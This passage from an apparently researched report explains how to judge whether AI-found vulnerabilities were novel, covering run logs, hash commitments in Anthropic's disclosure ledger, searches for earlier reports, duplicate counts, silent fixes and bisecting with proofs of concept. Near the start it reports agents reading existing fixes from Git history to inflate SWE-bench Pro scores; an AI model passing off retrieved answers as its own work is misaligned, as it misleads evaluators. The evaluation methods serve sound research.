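| Newer installed software | A test that fails on the source code under review but passes on the installed copy |
| Training data | Perhaps a mention of an older bug, but often nothing |

The order of events matters most. If the model describes the flaw before it reads the old fix, the idea did not come from the fix. The log must therefore include every command and its output, with times. Searching the log for the function's name, the fix's commit number and distinctive words from the advisory will find most of the relevant passages.

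Evaluators should also record network traffic from outside the agent, because the agent's own log may leave out things its makers did not think worth recording. Le and colleagues found that closed-source agents can behave in ways their documentation doesn't make obvious. In one case, such behaviour in Claude Code caused unintended timeouts.

If a run's log contains the answer, the model had help but may not have needed it. When Cursor sealed the Git history and restricted the network, the score of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, so the 14-point drop suggests that the model could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks by itself. This estimate is rough because it assumes that sealing the environment didn't affect the other tasks and that the auditing model classified the runs correctly. An evaluator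 who finds a leak in a log should remove the leak and repeat the search.

A clean log can rule out help from the files and the network, but it can't rule out recall from training, because a model that remembers a bug may open the right file and report it.

### Hash commitments step by step

An evaluator may also need to prove that the report existed by a certain date without publishing the details before the maintainers have fixed the bug. A hash commitment makes this possible. The evaluator publishes a fingerprint of the report, and others can check the report against it once the full text is released. The fingerprint is a fixed-length string computed by a hash function, and changing a single character of the report produces a completely different string.

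Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure for its ledger:

1. Anthropic writes the finding as a JSON document, a text made up of named fields. The fields include the project, the target commit, the discovery time, the description, the steps to reproduce the bug and a separate hash of the proof of concept. A field is "null" if its content was unknown or if Anthropic left it out.
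2. It puts the document into a canonical form, with the field names sorted, no spaces between the elements and the text encoded as UTF-8. Otherwise two copies with the same content could differ by a space and have different hashes.
3. It computes the SHA-3-512 hash of the document, which is 512 bits long, or 128 characters in the ledger's notation.
4. It publishes the hash with a commitment date. Once the report has gone to the maintainers, it adds the discovery date, the severity and the status.
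5. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and releases the document.
6. Anyone can then download the document, compute its hash and compare the result with the hash in the ledger.

Nobody can feasibly recover the document from its hash, so publishing the hash doesn't give attackers the bug. It is also infeasible to construct two documents with the same hash, so Anthropic cannot commit to one text and release another.

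A match proves that the released text existed by the time the hash became public, but not that the bug was unknown, since anyone could hash a copy of somebody else's advisory. The April post used a shorter SHA-3 hash for bugs not yet ready for publication. In a footnote to it, Carlini and colleagues concede that a commitment proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

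A match also doesn't prove how anyone found the bug. The ledger's documents have no field for the model version, the prompt or the run log. The longest field in the FreeBSD entry contains an email to the project from a researcher who signs as Nicholas. He writes that he used a language model to find the bug, but checked it and wrote the email himself. He also names the 2008 commit that introduced the faulty code, so somebody had probably looked at the version history by then. He doesn't say whether the model could read that history during its search.

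Someone could also publish thousands of hashes and release only the documents that turned out well. Anthropic limits this by never removing a hash, so withdrawn and duplicate entries stay in the ledger.

### The dates in the FreeBSD entry

The FreeBSD entry shows why the date beside a hash needs checking. These are the main dates from the entry, the CVE catalogue and the launch of the ledger:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
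|---|---|
| 19 March | Anthropic sends the report, and FreeBSD acknowledges it |
| 20 March, 13:19 UTC | The ledger's commitment date, and the "discovered_at" time inside the document |
| 24 March | FreeBSD reserves the CVE number |
| 25 March | FreeBSD releases a patch |
| 26 March | The CVE entry appears |
| 14 May, 22:41 UTC | The "created_at" time inside the document |
| 22 May | Anthropic opens the ledger |
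| 2 June | Anthropic's stated date for revealing the finding |

The commitment date is 20 March, but the document behind the hash contains a time from 14 May. Nobody can compute a document's hash before its text is complete, so unless someone entered a future date, Anthropic computed this hash on 14 May or later, at least seven weeks after the bug was public. The hash does not show that Anthropic had the report in March.

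In other entries, the creation time comes before the commitment date, as expected. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-WG9N02WM · libjxl* (2026), about a flaw in an image library, has a creation time of 29 March and a commitment date of 9 April. For Anthropic's *ANT-2026-YMN2QG55 · libjxl* (2026), the dates are 24 March and 7 May. The reversed order in the FreeBSD entry is therefore not a general feature of the ledger.

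A plausible innocent explanation is that Anthropic handled the bug by email in March, entered it into its tracking system in May and filled in the earlier dates from its records. The FreeBSD entry's timeline lists "Reported to tracker" on 14 May, the same date as the creation time. The commitment date also supports this explanation, since it matches the "discovered_at" time to the minute and so looks like a copy of it. The "discovered_at" time is itself doubtful as the moment of discovery, because the timeline shows Anthropic sending the report the day before.

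In the 2 November update to its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) warns that the commitment date "comes from our records" and can be earlier than the date when the company computed the hash or first listed it. In the original text, from May, Anthropic wrote more confidently that the ledger allowed a finding's "existence and commitment date" to be proved without revealing its content. A hash on the company's own site cannot prove a commitment date that the company fills in itself.

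The reveal dates have a similar problem. The ledger entry for CVE-2026-4747 now gives 2 June as its reveal date, but Garrity noted that the CVE was missing from the ledger in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a post of 9 June for the security firm VulnCheck. The hash could have been in the ledger by then without the project's name, but the public could not yet have connected it to FreeBSD. After the next large update, Garrity concluded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the reveal dates did not match the days on which findings appeared.

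FreeBSD's records are better evidence for the March date. The project reserved a CVE number on 24 March and released a patch the next day, so its maintainers knew of the bug by then. These records don't depend on Anthropic's ledger but, like the ledger, they don't show how the model found the bug.

### What an outside timestamp would add

An outside timestamp is a statement by someone other than the finder that a hash existed at a certain time, so the date doesn't depend on the finder's own records. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the current time, or the finder can send the hash to a public mailing list that many people archive.

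On 23 May, Coopersmith (2026) described the new ledger in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a public security mailing list, and noted that it had up to 1,611 entries. The message is good evidence that the ledger existed that day. But he did not include the hashes, so nobody can use the message to check whether the ledger already contained the FreeBSD hash. One hash of the complete ledger file would have dated every entry in it, provided that someone kept the file.

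To be useful, a timestamp has to be earlier than the first public description or fix of the bug. For CVE-2026-4747, a timestamp from 20 March would have shown that Anthropic had its report before FreeBSD released the patch, and so had not based the report on it. A timestamp from 14 May could not show that, however trustworthy the timestamping service.

This matters more when finders hold many unreported bugs. Garrity counted 18 findings in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In each case, the model may have found the bug before the patch and the finding then waited for human review, or the model may have searched an old copy of the code after the fix was public. The report date doesn't show which happened. The ledger's documents have a field for the target commit, which would help, but it is empty in the FreeBSD entry and both libjxl entries.

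An evaluator can avoid this gap with two timestamps. The first, obtained before the search starts, should cover a plan that specifies the model version, code commit, prompt, tools, network settings and number of runs. The second, obtained as soon as the search ends, should cover the bug report, the proof of concept and the logs of all runs, including failed ones. Outsiders could then check that nobody changed the conditions or dropped inconvenient runs after seeing the result.

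## Searching for earlier reports of the same bug

A timestamp can show when a finder had a report, but not whether someone else reported the bug earlier. To find out, the evaluator has to search the public record, decide whether anything found there describes the same bug, and ask the maintainers about private reports.

### Where to look, and in what order

Two people rarely describe a bug in the same words, so the search terms should come from the code: the vulnerable function, the file, any earlier names for either, and nearby error messages. A phrase like "buffer overflow" brings up too many results, and it misses reports by people who saw only a crash. It makes sense to begin with the best-organised records:

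1. **Vulnerability databases.** These are the CVE catalogue, OSV (a Google-run database that combines advisories from many sources and lists the affected versions) and the GitHub Advisory Database, whose entries have numbers beginning with GHSA.
2. **The project's issues and pull requests.** A pull request is a proposed change to the code. The search has to include closed items, because maintainers may have closed an early report as harmless or because they couldn't reproduce the problem.
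3. **Mailing lists.** The project's own lists come first, then oss-security, the public list where people announce and discuss flaws in open-source software.
4. **Public fuzzing trackers.** Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source projects and opens its reports to the public after a fix or a deadline. Another Google service, syzbot, fuzzes Linux and other kernels and publishes the crashes, including ones that nobody has repaired. These reports often contain little more than a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at the time of the crash, so the function's name is the best search term.
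5. **Distributors' patches.** Debian, Red Hat and others package software for their users and sometimes repair it themselves. A distributor's patch may fix a bug that is still present upstream.

An evaluator who finds a match should keep searching, because the earliest record is the one to compare with the training cutoff. If the flaw is in a library that the project has copied, the evaluator should search that library's records too. For example, one finding that Anthropic lists under libgit2 is in the project's bundled copy of PCRE, a text-matching library.

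Failing to find a bug in the databases is weak evidence by itself that nobody had reported it. When Joe traced the fix for the OpenSC bug that Claude had found, the project's security page listed nothing more recent than 2024. The databases are also poorly linked. In June, Garrity found that Anthropic's ledger listed CVE numbers for only 14 of the vulnerabilities it revealed, although all of them had one.

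The evaluator should read the comments in an issue tracker as well as the titles. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often different people find the same vulnerability. In one case, two parties reported the same Chrome bug a week apart in March 2012. Google had found it too, but the record of that is a comment a Chrome security team member added in April.

The evaluator should write down each query and its date, then repeat the search a few months later, when some private reports will have become public. Any of these written before the finding counts as an earlier report, even if it was private at the time.

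### Deciding whether two reports describe one bug

Two reports describe the same bug if the same mistake in the code (the root cause) produced both problems and a single repair fixes both. The crash location and the wording of the reports are only clues to whether the bug is the same.

Suppose a function copies a user name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. One person sends a long name over the network, and the program crashes in that function. Someone else puts a long name in a settings file, and the program crashes later, in a different function that uses the overwritten memory. A single length check would prevent both crashes, so they come from the same bug even though they look unrelated. A third person makes the program crash on the same line as the first, but with a short name, because another part of the program had already released the buffer. The length check wouldn't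 prevent this crash, so it comes from a different bug.

The evaluator can test whether two reports describe the same bug by applying the fix for one and running the other's proof of concept, then doing the reverse. If a proof of concept still works, the bugs are probably different. But an incomplete fix can leave part of the same bug open, and a fix that removes a whole feature can stop unrelated bugs, so the evaluator also has to read the code and identify the mistake behind each report.

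The flaws in Stagefright, Android's media library, show why the repair matters. People often spoke of "the Stagefright bug", but Herr and colleagues treated the related flaws as separate vulnerabilities because the patch for the original flaw did not stop many of them.

A tracker's "duplicate" label doesn't prove that two reports describe the same bug. Herr and colleagues checked a Chrome bug with two later reports, both from other people, that the tracker had marked as duplicates. One concerned different software and nobody could reproduce the other, so they counted neither.

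Crash locations and CVE numbers cause similar problems in Anthropic's dashboard. One finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, has the title "Heap-buffer-overflow in sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc:827". That file belongs to a memory-checking tool, not FreeRDP, so unrelated bugs in other programs tested with the tool could have the same title. The finding has two CVE numbers, and three GitHub advisories each link to the same three FreeRDP findings, including this one. A FreeBSD finding also has two CVE numbers, but its title names two flaws in different parts of the kernel. In both cases, a reader couldn't tell how many bugs there are by counting the CVE numbers.

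### What a public search cannot see

Many projects keep security reports in private trackers until they have a fix, and sometimes afterwards. The Ghostscript fix referred to a bug entry that outsiders could not open. Herr and colleagues had the same difficulty with Android, because Google kept some reports in a tracker that only its employees could read. A Google employee had to match those reports with the public ones. The researchers also asked Apple, Microsoft and Cisco for records but could not obtain any.

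Some reports never become public. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, the kernel's security team keeps the reports it receives confidential "in perpetuity", so an outsider may see a fix but not the report that led to it. The team can also hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, if the reporter or an affected party asks.

Companies that search for bugs with AI also hold many unpublished findings. Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026, but those the company has not yet revealed show little more than a hash, so nobody can search them for a description of a bug. If another company's model found a bug in one of these entries, outsiders could not tell that it had been found before.

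The evaluator therefore has to ask the maintainers, and specific questions are more useful than "is this new?":

- Had anyone reported this bug to you before the date of the finding, and if so, when?
- Did that report describe the same mistake in the code?
- Did anyone on the project already know of the bug, or was a fix in progress?
- Have you ever rejected a report of it?
- Do you have older reports that nobody has read yet?

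The last question matters because many projects have fallen behind on bug reports. *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), a talk by developers of internet name-server software, gave figures for one such program, BIND. By 20 May its team had worked through 130 outside reports that year, with 20 more waiting, along with 500 internal findings. Fewer than 10% of the reports were valid. An earlier report of the bug could have been anywhere in that queue.

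Maintainers may also decline to answer because they promised a reporter confidentiality. Even a clear "no" rules out only reports made to the project, since someone may have found the bug and kept it secret.

### What Anthropic's counts measure

The 2 November dashboard shows 37,966 candidates, which are crashes or suspected vulnerabilities counted before anyone has reviewed them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as valid.

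The 94.2% is the share of findings that were valid, not the share that were new. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if it later learns that someone had already reported the bug or that the maintainers don't intend to fix it. If the firms reviewed 100 real bugs that were all public already, the rate would be 100%. Anthropic doesn't publish how many of the 6,009 bugs other people had already reported, so nobody can work out a novelty rate from the dashboard.

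The figure of 629 vulnerabilities patched upstream doesn't show that Anthropic was the first to report them. Anthropic's glossary restricts the figure to patches that landed after Anthropic sent its report, but someone else could have reported the same bug a week earlier and prompted the patch.

The labels on individual findings are more informative, but Anthropic uses "duplicate" in two senses. In the table below, a "finding card" is the page for a single finding that Anthropic has revealed.

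| Label | Where it appears | Meaning | Does it indicate that others knew of the bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Ledger | The bug is the same as another of Anthropic's own findings | No |
| Duplicate | Verdict on a finding card | The bug was already known, or someone had reported it separately | Yes |
| Withdrawn | Ledger | For example, Anthropic retracted the finding, found that it duplicated a known issue, or edited its details and so gave it a new hash and entry | Only sometimes |

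One bug can therefore have more than one entry. In June, Garrity linked CVE-2026-26980, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost, to an entry ending in H5T8XKWR. The November dashboard links the same CVE number to an entry ending in 69D8H6RP. Anthropic may have replaced the earlier entry or marked it as a duplicate.

In the November update, Anthropic lowered three totals: findings reported to maintainers (now 5,087), findings reported directly without outside review (now 3,225), and findings that maintainers had acknowledged (now 3,635). Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reported findings because they duplicated its other findings. It also removed some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had apparently received the same bug from Anthropic more than once, and those repeats are not evidence that several people found it independently.

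The correction also changes how to read earlier counts. About five months after Anthropic launched the programme in April, Garrity found that the ledger listed 2,736 of 26,153 claimed findings. Of these, 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn. Only 2 were marked as duplicates, probably because Anthropic had not yet thoroughly compared its findings with one another.

Garrity questioned Anthropic's validity rate, then 91.4%, because withdrawn and duplicate entries outnumbered fixed ones. This is weak evidence against the rate, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits a valid finding, and another 2,096 entries were reports that maintainers had received but that were not recorded as fixed in the ledger. The 245 withdrawals also can't be used as a count of previously known bugs.

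In at least one clear case, described by Garrity, the security company AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL vulnerability well before Anthropic reported it. Delays make such overlaps more likely. In June Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its backlog at its pace until then, and he expected others to find many of the same bugs in the meantime. A bug that was unknown when a model found it may be known by the time the maintainers hear of it, so a claim of novelty needs to specify which date it refers to.

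### When several people find a bug at once

In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, asked on the oss-security list whether embargoes still made sense now that many researchers were using language models. He worried that the companies running the models would train them on users' prompts and results, passing one researcher's finding to another. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that anyone who asked a model a similar question should expect a similar result, and that bugs found this way "should be considered already publicly known".

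Clemens Lang of Red Hat supported Bachmeyer's view with the duplicate reports he had seen during embargoes, and Bagnall added his estimate for Samba. The Linux developers have since adopted that view as a rule. In the kernel documentation, they now tell anyone who found a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Help Net Security quotes Linus Torvalds as saying "the chances are somebody else found it too".

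This is a sensible rule for deciding how to report a bug, because wrongly assuming that a bug is secret can do a lot of harm. But the rule can't show that anyone knew of a particular bug. Bagnall is the only one of these maintainers who gives a rate, and it is a rough estimate.

Others in the thread had different experiences. Peter Gutmann found that Claude Opus produced at least some different findings each time it was asked the same question. A vendor called ROI AI had reported "a dozen or so" bugs to one project without hearing that any was a duplicate. That is weaker evidence, since the project may not have compared the reports yet, and the first person to report a bug wouldn't normally be told it is a duplicate.

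Gutmann's observation and the maintainers' complaints can both be right. Suppose each run independently has a 1% chance of finding a certain bug. The chance that two given runs both find it is 1 in 10,000, but if people around the world make 500 runs, the chance that at least two find it is about 96%. So a model's results can vary from run to run while maintainers still receive many duplicates. This variation also helps explain why Echo's comparison of three models found so little overlap.

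Several explanations are possible when different people report one bug at the same time:

- **Shared training.** Their models may all have learned from the same text about a related defect. Stanley's worry is a version of this, but it can't explain reports that arrive on the same day.
- **Shared tools.** Torvalds blames "different people finding the same things with the same tools". Software that ranks files in the same way will send different people's models to the same code.
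- **An easy bug.** The flaw may be plain to any competent reader who looks at that file.
- **A shared lead.** A recent commit, talk or blog post may have drawn everyone's attention to the same code.

Simultaneous discovery also happened before language models, when shared training data can't have been the cause. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for more than two years until Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within a few days of each other in 2014.

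Bagnall's message is weak evidence against shared training as the main cause of the models' agreement on real bugs in 2026. He thinks the invalid reports Samba receives are "all invalid in their own ways". If the models were mostly repeating what they had learned from the same texts, one might expect them to share some errors too. Since they seem to agree on real bugs but not on mistakes, this suggests that they are responding to the code. However, this is one developer's impression, and recall of accurate text could produce the same pattern.

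An evaluator can narrow down why several finders reported the same bug. If an ordinary fuzzer or a much older model also finds it, the bug is probably easy to find. If people find it only with a certain tool, the tool may be directing them to it. Asking the finders why they looked at that file may reveal a shared lead. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, thinks that a determined researcher could find the same problems by running a small model several times, and that bigger models just find them faster. If he is right, the number of runs may explain the duplicate reports better than any one model's knowledge does. The number of finders alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so it should not be treated as evidence for or against recall.

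### Older estimates of rediscovery

Well before the current wave of AI reports, researchers tried to measure how often different people find the same bug. Herr and colleagues collected records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7% of them. They could observe repeat reports only between the first report and the public announcement, because people have little reason to report a bug that is already public.

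The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, while only 2 of 57 OpenSSL bugs had a second finder. At least part of the difference may come from record-keeping, because OpenSSL's records showed when several people shared credit for a bug, but not when the project had merged duplicate reports.

The researchers also had to correct their first version. Chrome's tracker had labelled some bugs as duplicates because Google's automatic fuzzing system, or the same person, had reported them twice. After the researchers checked the records by hand and added some newly accessible ones, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about 3%. Anthropic's November correction dealt with much the same problem.

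*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used data the RAND Corporation had obtained on more than 200 zero-day exploits, which a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. After a year, others had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. CyberScoop gives figures of 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
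|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Mostly serious bugs in four projects that at least two parties reported before the public announcement | 12.7% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Bugs in a private stockpile that others found and disclosed within a year | About 5.7% |
| Bagnall | Valid security bugs in Samba with more than one report, in 2026 | "Maybe a third" |

These figures measure different things because Herr and colleagues counted a second report even if the bug was still private, whereas Ablon and Bogart could count a bug only once it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND dataset is also small and may not be typical. If two secret groups held the same vulnerability, it would not have shown up as an overlap.

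Bagnall's estimate is higher than both older figures, which fits the maintainers' view that language models have increased duplication. It doesn't show by how much, because Android's rate was already above 20% in data from 2015 and 2016, and Bagnall was estimating from memory for a single project.

The RAND study also found that exploits and the vulnerabilities behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A group can evidently know of a bug for years without leaving a public trace for a search to find. Such secrets matter less for the question of what the model knew, because they would not have reached the training data unless someone wrote them down where the model's developer could collect them. For that question, a more serious problem is that the search can miss a public fix whose author never mentioned that it removed a vulnerability.

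## Finding fixes made without a security notice

In July 2026 the security team Hacktron got into OpenAI's help forum through a flaw in libheif, a library that decodes images. *Hacking OpenAI* (Hacktron, 2026) reports that the libheif project had fixed the flaw the year before without documenting the change as a security fix, and that the change received no CVE number. The forum ran an older copy that still had the flaw. The fix was visible in libheif's public repository, but by that account no advisory mentioned it.

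A model can learn about a vulnerability from a fix made without a security notice, though less easily than from an advisory, because it has to infer the flaw from the changed code.

### Why fixes go unlabelled

Maintainers sometimes fix a bug without seeing that it affects security. A user reports a crash on an odd file, the maintainer adds a length check, and nobody asks whether an attacker could have used the crash to run code. The security consequence may also be hard to see from the code change. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a Linux flaw that let outsiders attack a server over the network without logging in. The fix was a four-line change from `kfree()`, which releases memory at once, to `kfree_rcu()`, which waits until every reader has finished with it. That flaw got a CVE number, but under a title like "fix memory handling" the same change would have looked like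 routine maintenance.

Other developers leave out the security consequence on purpose. *Fixseeker* (2025), a paper on detecting silent fixes, attributes this to disclosure guidelines that advise against mentioning security in commit messages. Attackers read public repositories, and a message that mentioned the flaw would alert them to it before users had installed the fix.

Some projects see no need for a notice once they have fixed the code. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 250 bug bounty reports that never led to a CVE. In 175 (70%), nobody explained why. In 51, someone stated that a fix already existed. In 33, someone had asked for a CVE and heard nothing back, and in 24 the bug seemed to pose little threat. Some reports fall into more than one group. The Linux kernel's security team also treats the fix as the end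 of its job. Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, wrote of one flaw that the team was done once the fix was in some stable kernels, and that the CVE came "after a while".

A rewrite can also remove a bug that nobody knew about. This could easily have happened in QEMU, a program that simulates a computer. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs*, a series of posts on bugs found with AI, QEMU used to let a graphics library set aside the memory for each image, and the library checked that the size calculation had not overflowed. In 2023 a developer moved this job into QEMU to support Windows displays, which created a flaw because the check no longer ran. If someone had later moved the job back for convenience, the flaw would have disappeared without anyone writing about it, and the public record could contain a fix for a bug that nobody had known about.

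### How common silent fixes are

*Learning to Catch Security Patches* (2020) collected known security patches from three projects and checked their commit messages for any of a list of security-related terms.

| Project | Security patches in the sample | Share with no security-related term |
|---|---|---|
| Wireshark (analyses network traffic) | 1,398 | 15.21% |
| Linux | 986 | 37.19% |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 495 | Up to 98.78% |

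The shares depend on the list of terms. "Check the length before copying" might match nothing on such a list, but a programmer can learn a good deal from it. On the other hand, the sample leaves out fixes whose security effect nobody noticed, so the share among all security fixes is probably higher.

According to an older figure cited in *SPI* (2021), developers patch almost 70% of open-source vulnerabilities before a vulnerability database lists them. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites Kroah-Hartman's argument that only a small fraction of the kernel's security fixes get a CVE, and that those fixes have been in the main branch for an average of 100 days by then. A fix can therefore be in a model's training data even if its CVE appeared after the cutoff. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) found that about a quarter of the advisories in its dataset had no CVE. These advisories did disclose the flaws,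 but the release notes for the flaws were less likely to mention security, and the advisories took longer to reach the databases.

These figures are at least five years old, and practice has changed since then. For instance, the kernel now has its own CVE team. The figures are a good reason to look for silent fixes, but they don't give the probability that a particular bug was fixed silently.

### Running the proof of concept on every branch

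A proof of concept lets the evaluator find a silent fix without guessing how its author described it:

1. Run the proof of concept on the version that the model searched, to confirm that it works there.
2. Run it on the newest development version and on every branch that the project still supports.
3. If it fails on one of them, bisect. Bisecting means testing the commit in the middle of the range, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating until one commit is left.
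4. Read that commit, its message, any linked issue and the discussion in which other developers reviewed it.
5. Compare the date on which the change became public with the training cutoff and with the version that the model searched.

Suppose the model searched commit 0, the newest version is commit 1,024, and the proof of concept crashes commit 0 but not commit 1,024. One of the 1,024 commits after commit 0 must have stopped the crash. If it was commit 700, the search goes like this:

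| Test | Commit tested | Result | Commits still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Crash | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No crash | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Crash | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | No crash | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Crash | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Crash | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Crash | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | No crash | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Crash | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Crash | 700 |

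Each test halves the number of candidates, so 1,024 commits need ten tests and a million need about twenty. The `git bisect` command chooses which commits to test and can run the test automatically. Some old commits won't compile, and skipping them may leave the evaluator with a handful of candidates to read instead of one.

The evaluator should then undo the change in the newest version and run the proof of concept again. If the crash comes back, the change was preventing it. If the evaluator bisected an old release branch, the change may be a backport, a copy of a fix that the project first made in newer code. In that case, the evaluator should use the date of the original fix, which is earlier.

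If the proof of concept still works on every branch, the project has probably not fixed the bug. Reading the newest code is a weaker check than running it. A QEMU bug report, *[Security] lsi53c895a* (2026), says that the faulty sequence was still in the main branch on 26 July, but that this finding was based on "source inspection only" and nobody had bisected to find where the bug was introduced or which stable branches had it. Evaluators should likewise record what they ran and what they only read.

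### When the test gives the wrong answer

A proof of concept can stop working even though the bug is still there. A newer version may reject the file earlier for an unrelated reason, rename an option or arrange memory differently. Full attacks are especially likely to break. Claude Opus 4.8 built an attack for Hacktron that worked only when address randomisation (a protection that moves a program's memory to unpredictable places) was switched off. The attack failed against the forum software's default settings, although the flaw was the same. An evaluator who used it as the test could have wrongly concluded that the default version was safe. A better test is the smallest input that triggers the faulty memory access, run with a tool that reports the access even if the program keeps running.

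Bugs that depend on timing need repeated tests. The Linux flaw with the four-line repair is one of these, because the attacker has to win a race against another processor core and may need many attempts. In the example above, seven of the ten tests fall on commits that still have the bug, and if the bug fails to trigger in any one of them, the search continues in the wrong half of the commits. If a proof of concept triggers the bug half the time, the chance of getting all seven right is 1 in 128 with one run per commit and about 99% with ten.

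A fix may also block only one path to the bug. *JLSEC-2026-1097*, an advisory in the Julia programming language's database, describes such a case in libheif. The project had added a check to stop a crafted file from making the program read beyond its memory, but the check contained an arithmetic overflow, so a different file could still cause the same bad read. The original proof of concept would presumably have failed on the repaired version, and bisecting would have led to the new check, even though the bug was still reachable. Repairs in several steps are not unusual, and *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) observes that many entries in the US National Vulnerability Database list more than one patch for a single CVE. After finding the change that stopped the crash, the evaluator should therefore look at later changes to the same function and try variants of the input. A partial fix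 can matter for recall too, because it shows a model where the bug was.

Testing the upstream branches won't reveal a fix that exists only in a fork (a separately developed copy of the project) or in a distributor's package. OSV's *ROOT-OS-DEBIAN-13-CVE-2025-68431* (2026) records that the company Root had fixed a libheif flaw in its Debian 13 packages by 20 January 2026. Debian didn't fix it in its own package until August, so for about half a year, whether a Debian 13 machine had the flaw depended on whose package it used.

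The version number can also mislead. Debian's *DSA-6417-1*, the notice for the August update, lists package 1.19.8-1 as vulnerable and 1.19.8-1+deb13u1 as fixed. Both contain libheif 1.19.8, and only the suffix shows that Debian added the fixes. The evaluator should record the full package version and run the proof of concept on the package itself.

### Detecting silent fixes automatically

Some bugs have no usable proof of concept, perhaps because the flaw is in the program's logic or triggering it takes special hardware. For these, the evaluator can use Git to list the commits that changed the vulnerable function, then read them. If there is too much to read, as can happen in a large project or after a rewrite that moved the code to other files, software can help pick out likely security fixes.

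The simplest detectors search commit messages for security-related words, so they miss fixes whose messages leave those words out. For OpenSSL, that could be nearly all of the fixes. Other detectors examine the changed code. *Fixseeker* points out that many fixes consist of several separate blocks of changed lines, which earlier code-based detectors handle poorly. For example, a new check in one block may make sense only alongside a changed variable in another.

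Language models have not made these fixes easy to find either. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (Li, 2025) tested 19 models on 19,448 samples from compiled programs, without source code or commit messages. Models that received only a prompt struggled to recognise security patches, even when the prompts were more elaborate. Further training helped more with samples in pseudo-code (an approximate reconstruction of the source) than in assembly (the processor's own instructions). On average, accuracy was 17.3 percentage points higher with pseudo-code and the false-alarm rate was 11.5 points lower. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had a harder task than an evaluator who can read source code, so newer models may well do better on ordinary commits.

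False alarms waste a lot of reviewing time because most commits have nothing to do with security. Suppose 10 of 1,024 commits are security fixes, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It will flag 9 real fixes and about 51 commits unrelated to security. Reading all 60 at twenty minutes each takes twenty hours, and there is still a one in ten chance that the detector missed the fix in question. *Learning to Catch Security Patches* collected 147,746 unlabelled Linux patches. If nearly all of those were unrelated to security, the same 5% rate would produce more than 7,000 false alarms.

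An evaluator already knows the bug and only needs to find out whether a commit fixed it. They can usually skip commits that don't affect the vulnerable function, its callers or the data it handles, which shortens the list considerably. When a proof of concept exists, bisecting with it takes less work than using a detector and is more reliable.

### What the date of the fix implies

Once the evaluator has found the fix, its date shows how the model could have learned of it.

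| When the fix became public | Could it have been in the training data? | Could the agent have read it during the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training cutoff | Yes | Yes, unless the evaluator removed it |
| Between the cutoff and the run | No | Yes, unless the evaluator removed it |
| After the report | No | No |

If the bug was fixed before the model's training cutoff, the model may have recalled it. If the fix came between the cutoff and the run, the run log is the main evidence. A fix made after the AI's finding was reported is often a response to that report and can't have been the source of the finding. In the last two cases, the training data could still have included an earlier report of the bug.

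The relevant date for a fix is its first public appearance, which can be well before any announcement, as the QEMU flaw shows. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, published an advisory that appears to describe this flaw. The advisory lists 15 October 2025 as the date of the report to QEMU and links to a patch whose web address contains the date 11 March 2026. QEMU released the repaired version on 21 April, and the advisory followed on 9 June. A model with training data up to the end of March, 70 days before the advisory, could have learned of the patch.

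Calif found the same flaw with Claude in an older QEMU that comes with UTM, a program for running other operating systems on a Mac. QEMU's developers had not backported the fix to that series. The first prompt asked for vulnerabilities that QEMU had patched since UTM's version, and the fix was already public. The researchers write that they "cannot tell from the transcript" whether Claude worked backwards from the fix or found the overflow by itself. To distinguish these possibilities, an evaluator could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before 11 March, give it no access to the web or later commits, and leave patched bugs out of the prompt.

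For long runs, dating events to the day may not be precise enough. Hackaday reports that OpenAI scanned the Linux kernel for about ten days in October 2026 and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary account full control of a machine. Over the same period, other contributors patched more than 100 other bugs of this kind, and about 300 more were under public discussion. An agent that could update its copy of the code during such a run might pick up ten or more relevant fixes a day. Keeping the code at one commit prevents this. If the code did change during the run, the evaluator should compare each finding with the fixes that landed between the start of the run and the model's first description of the bug.

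### Dating the libheif fix

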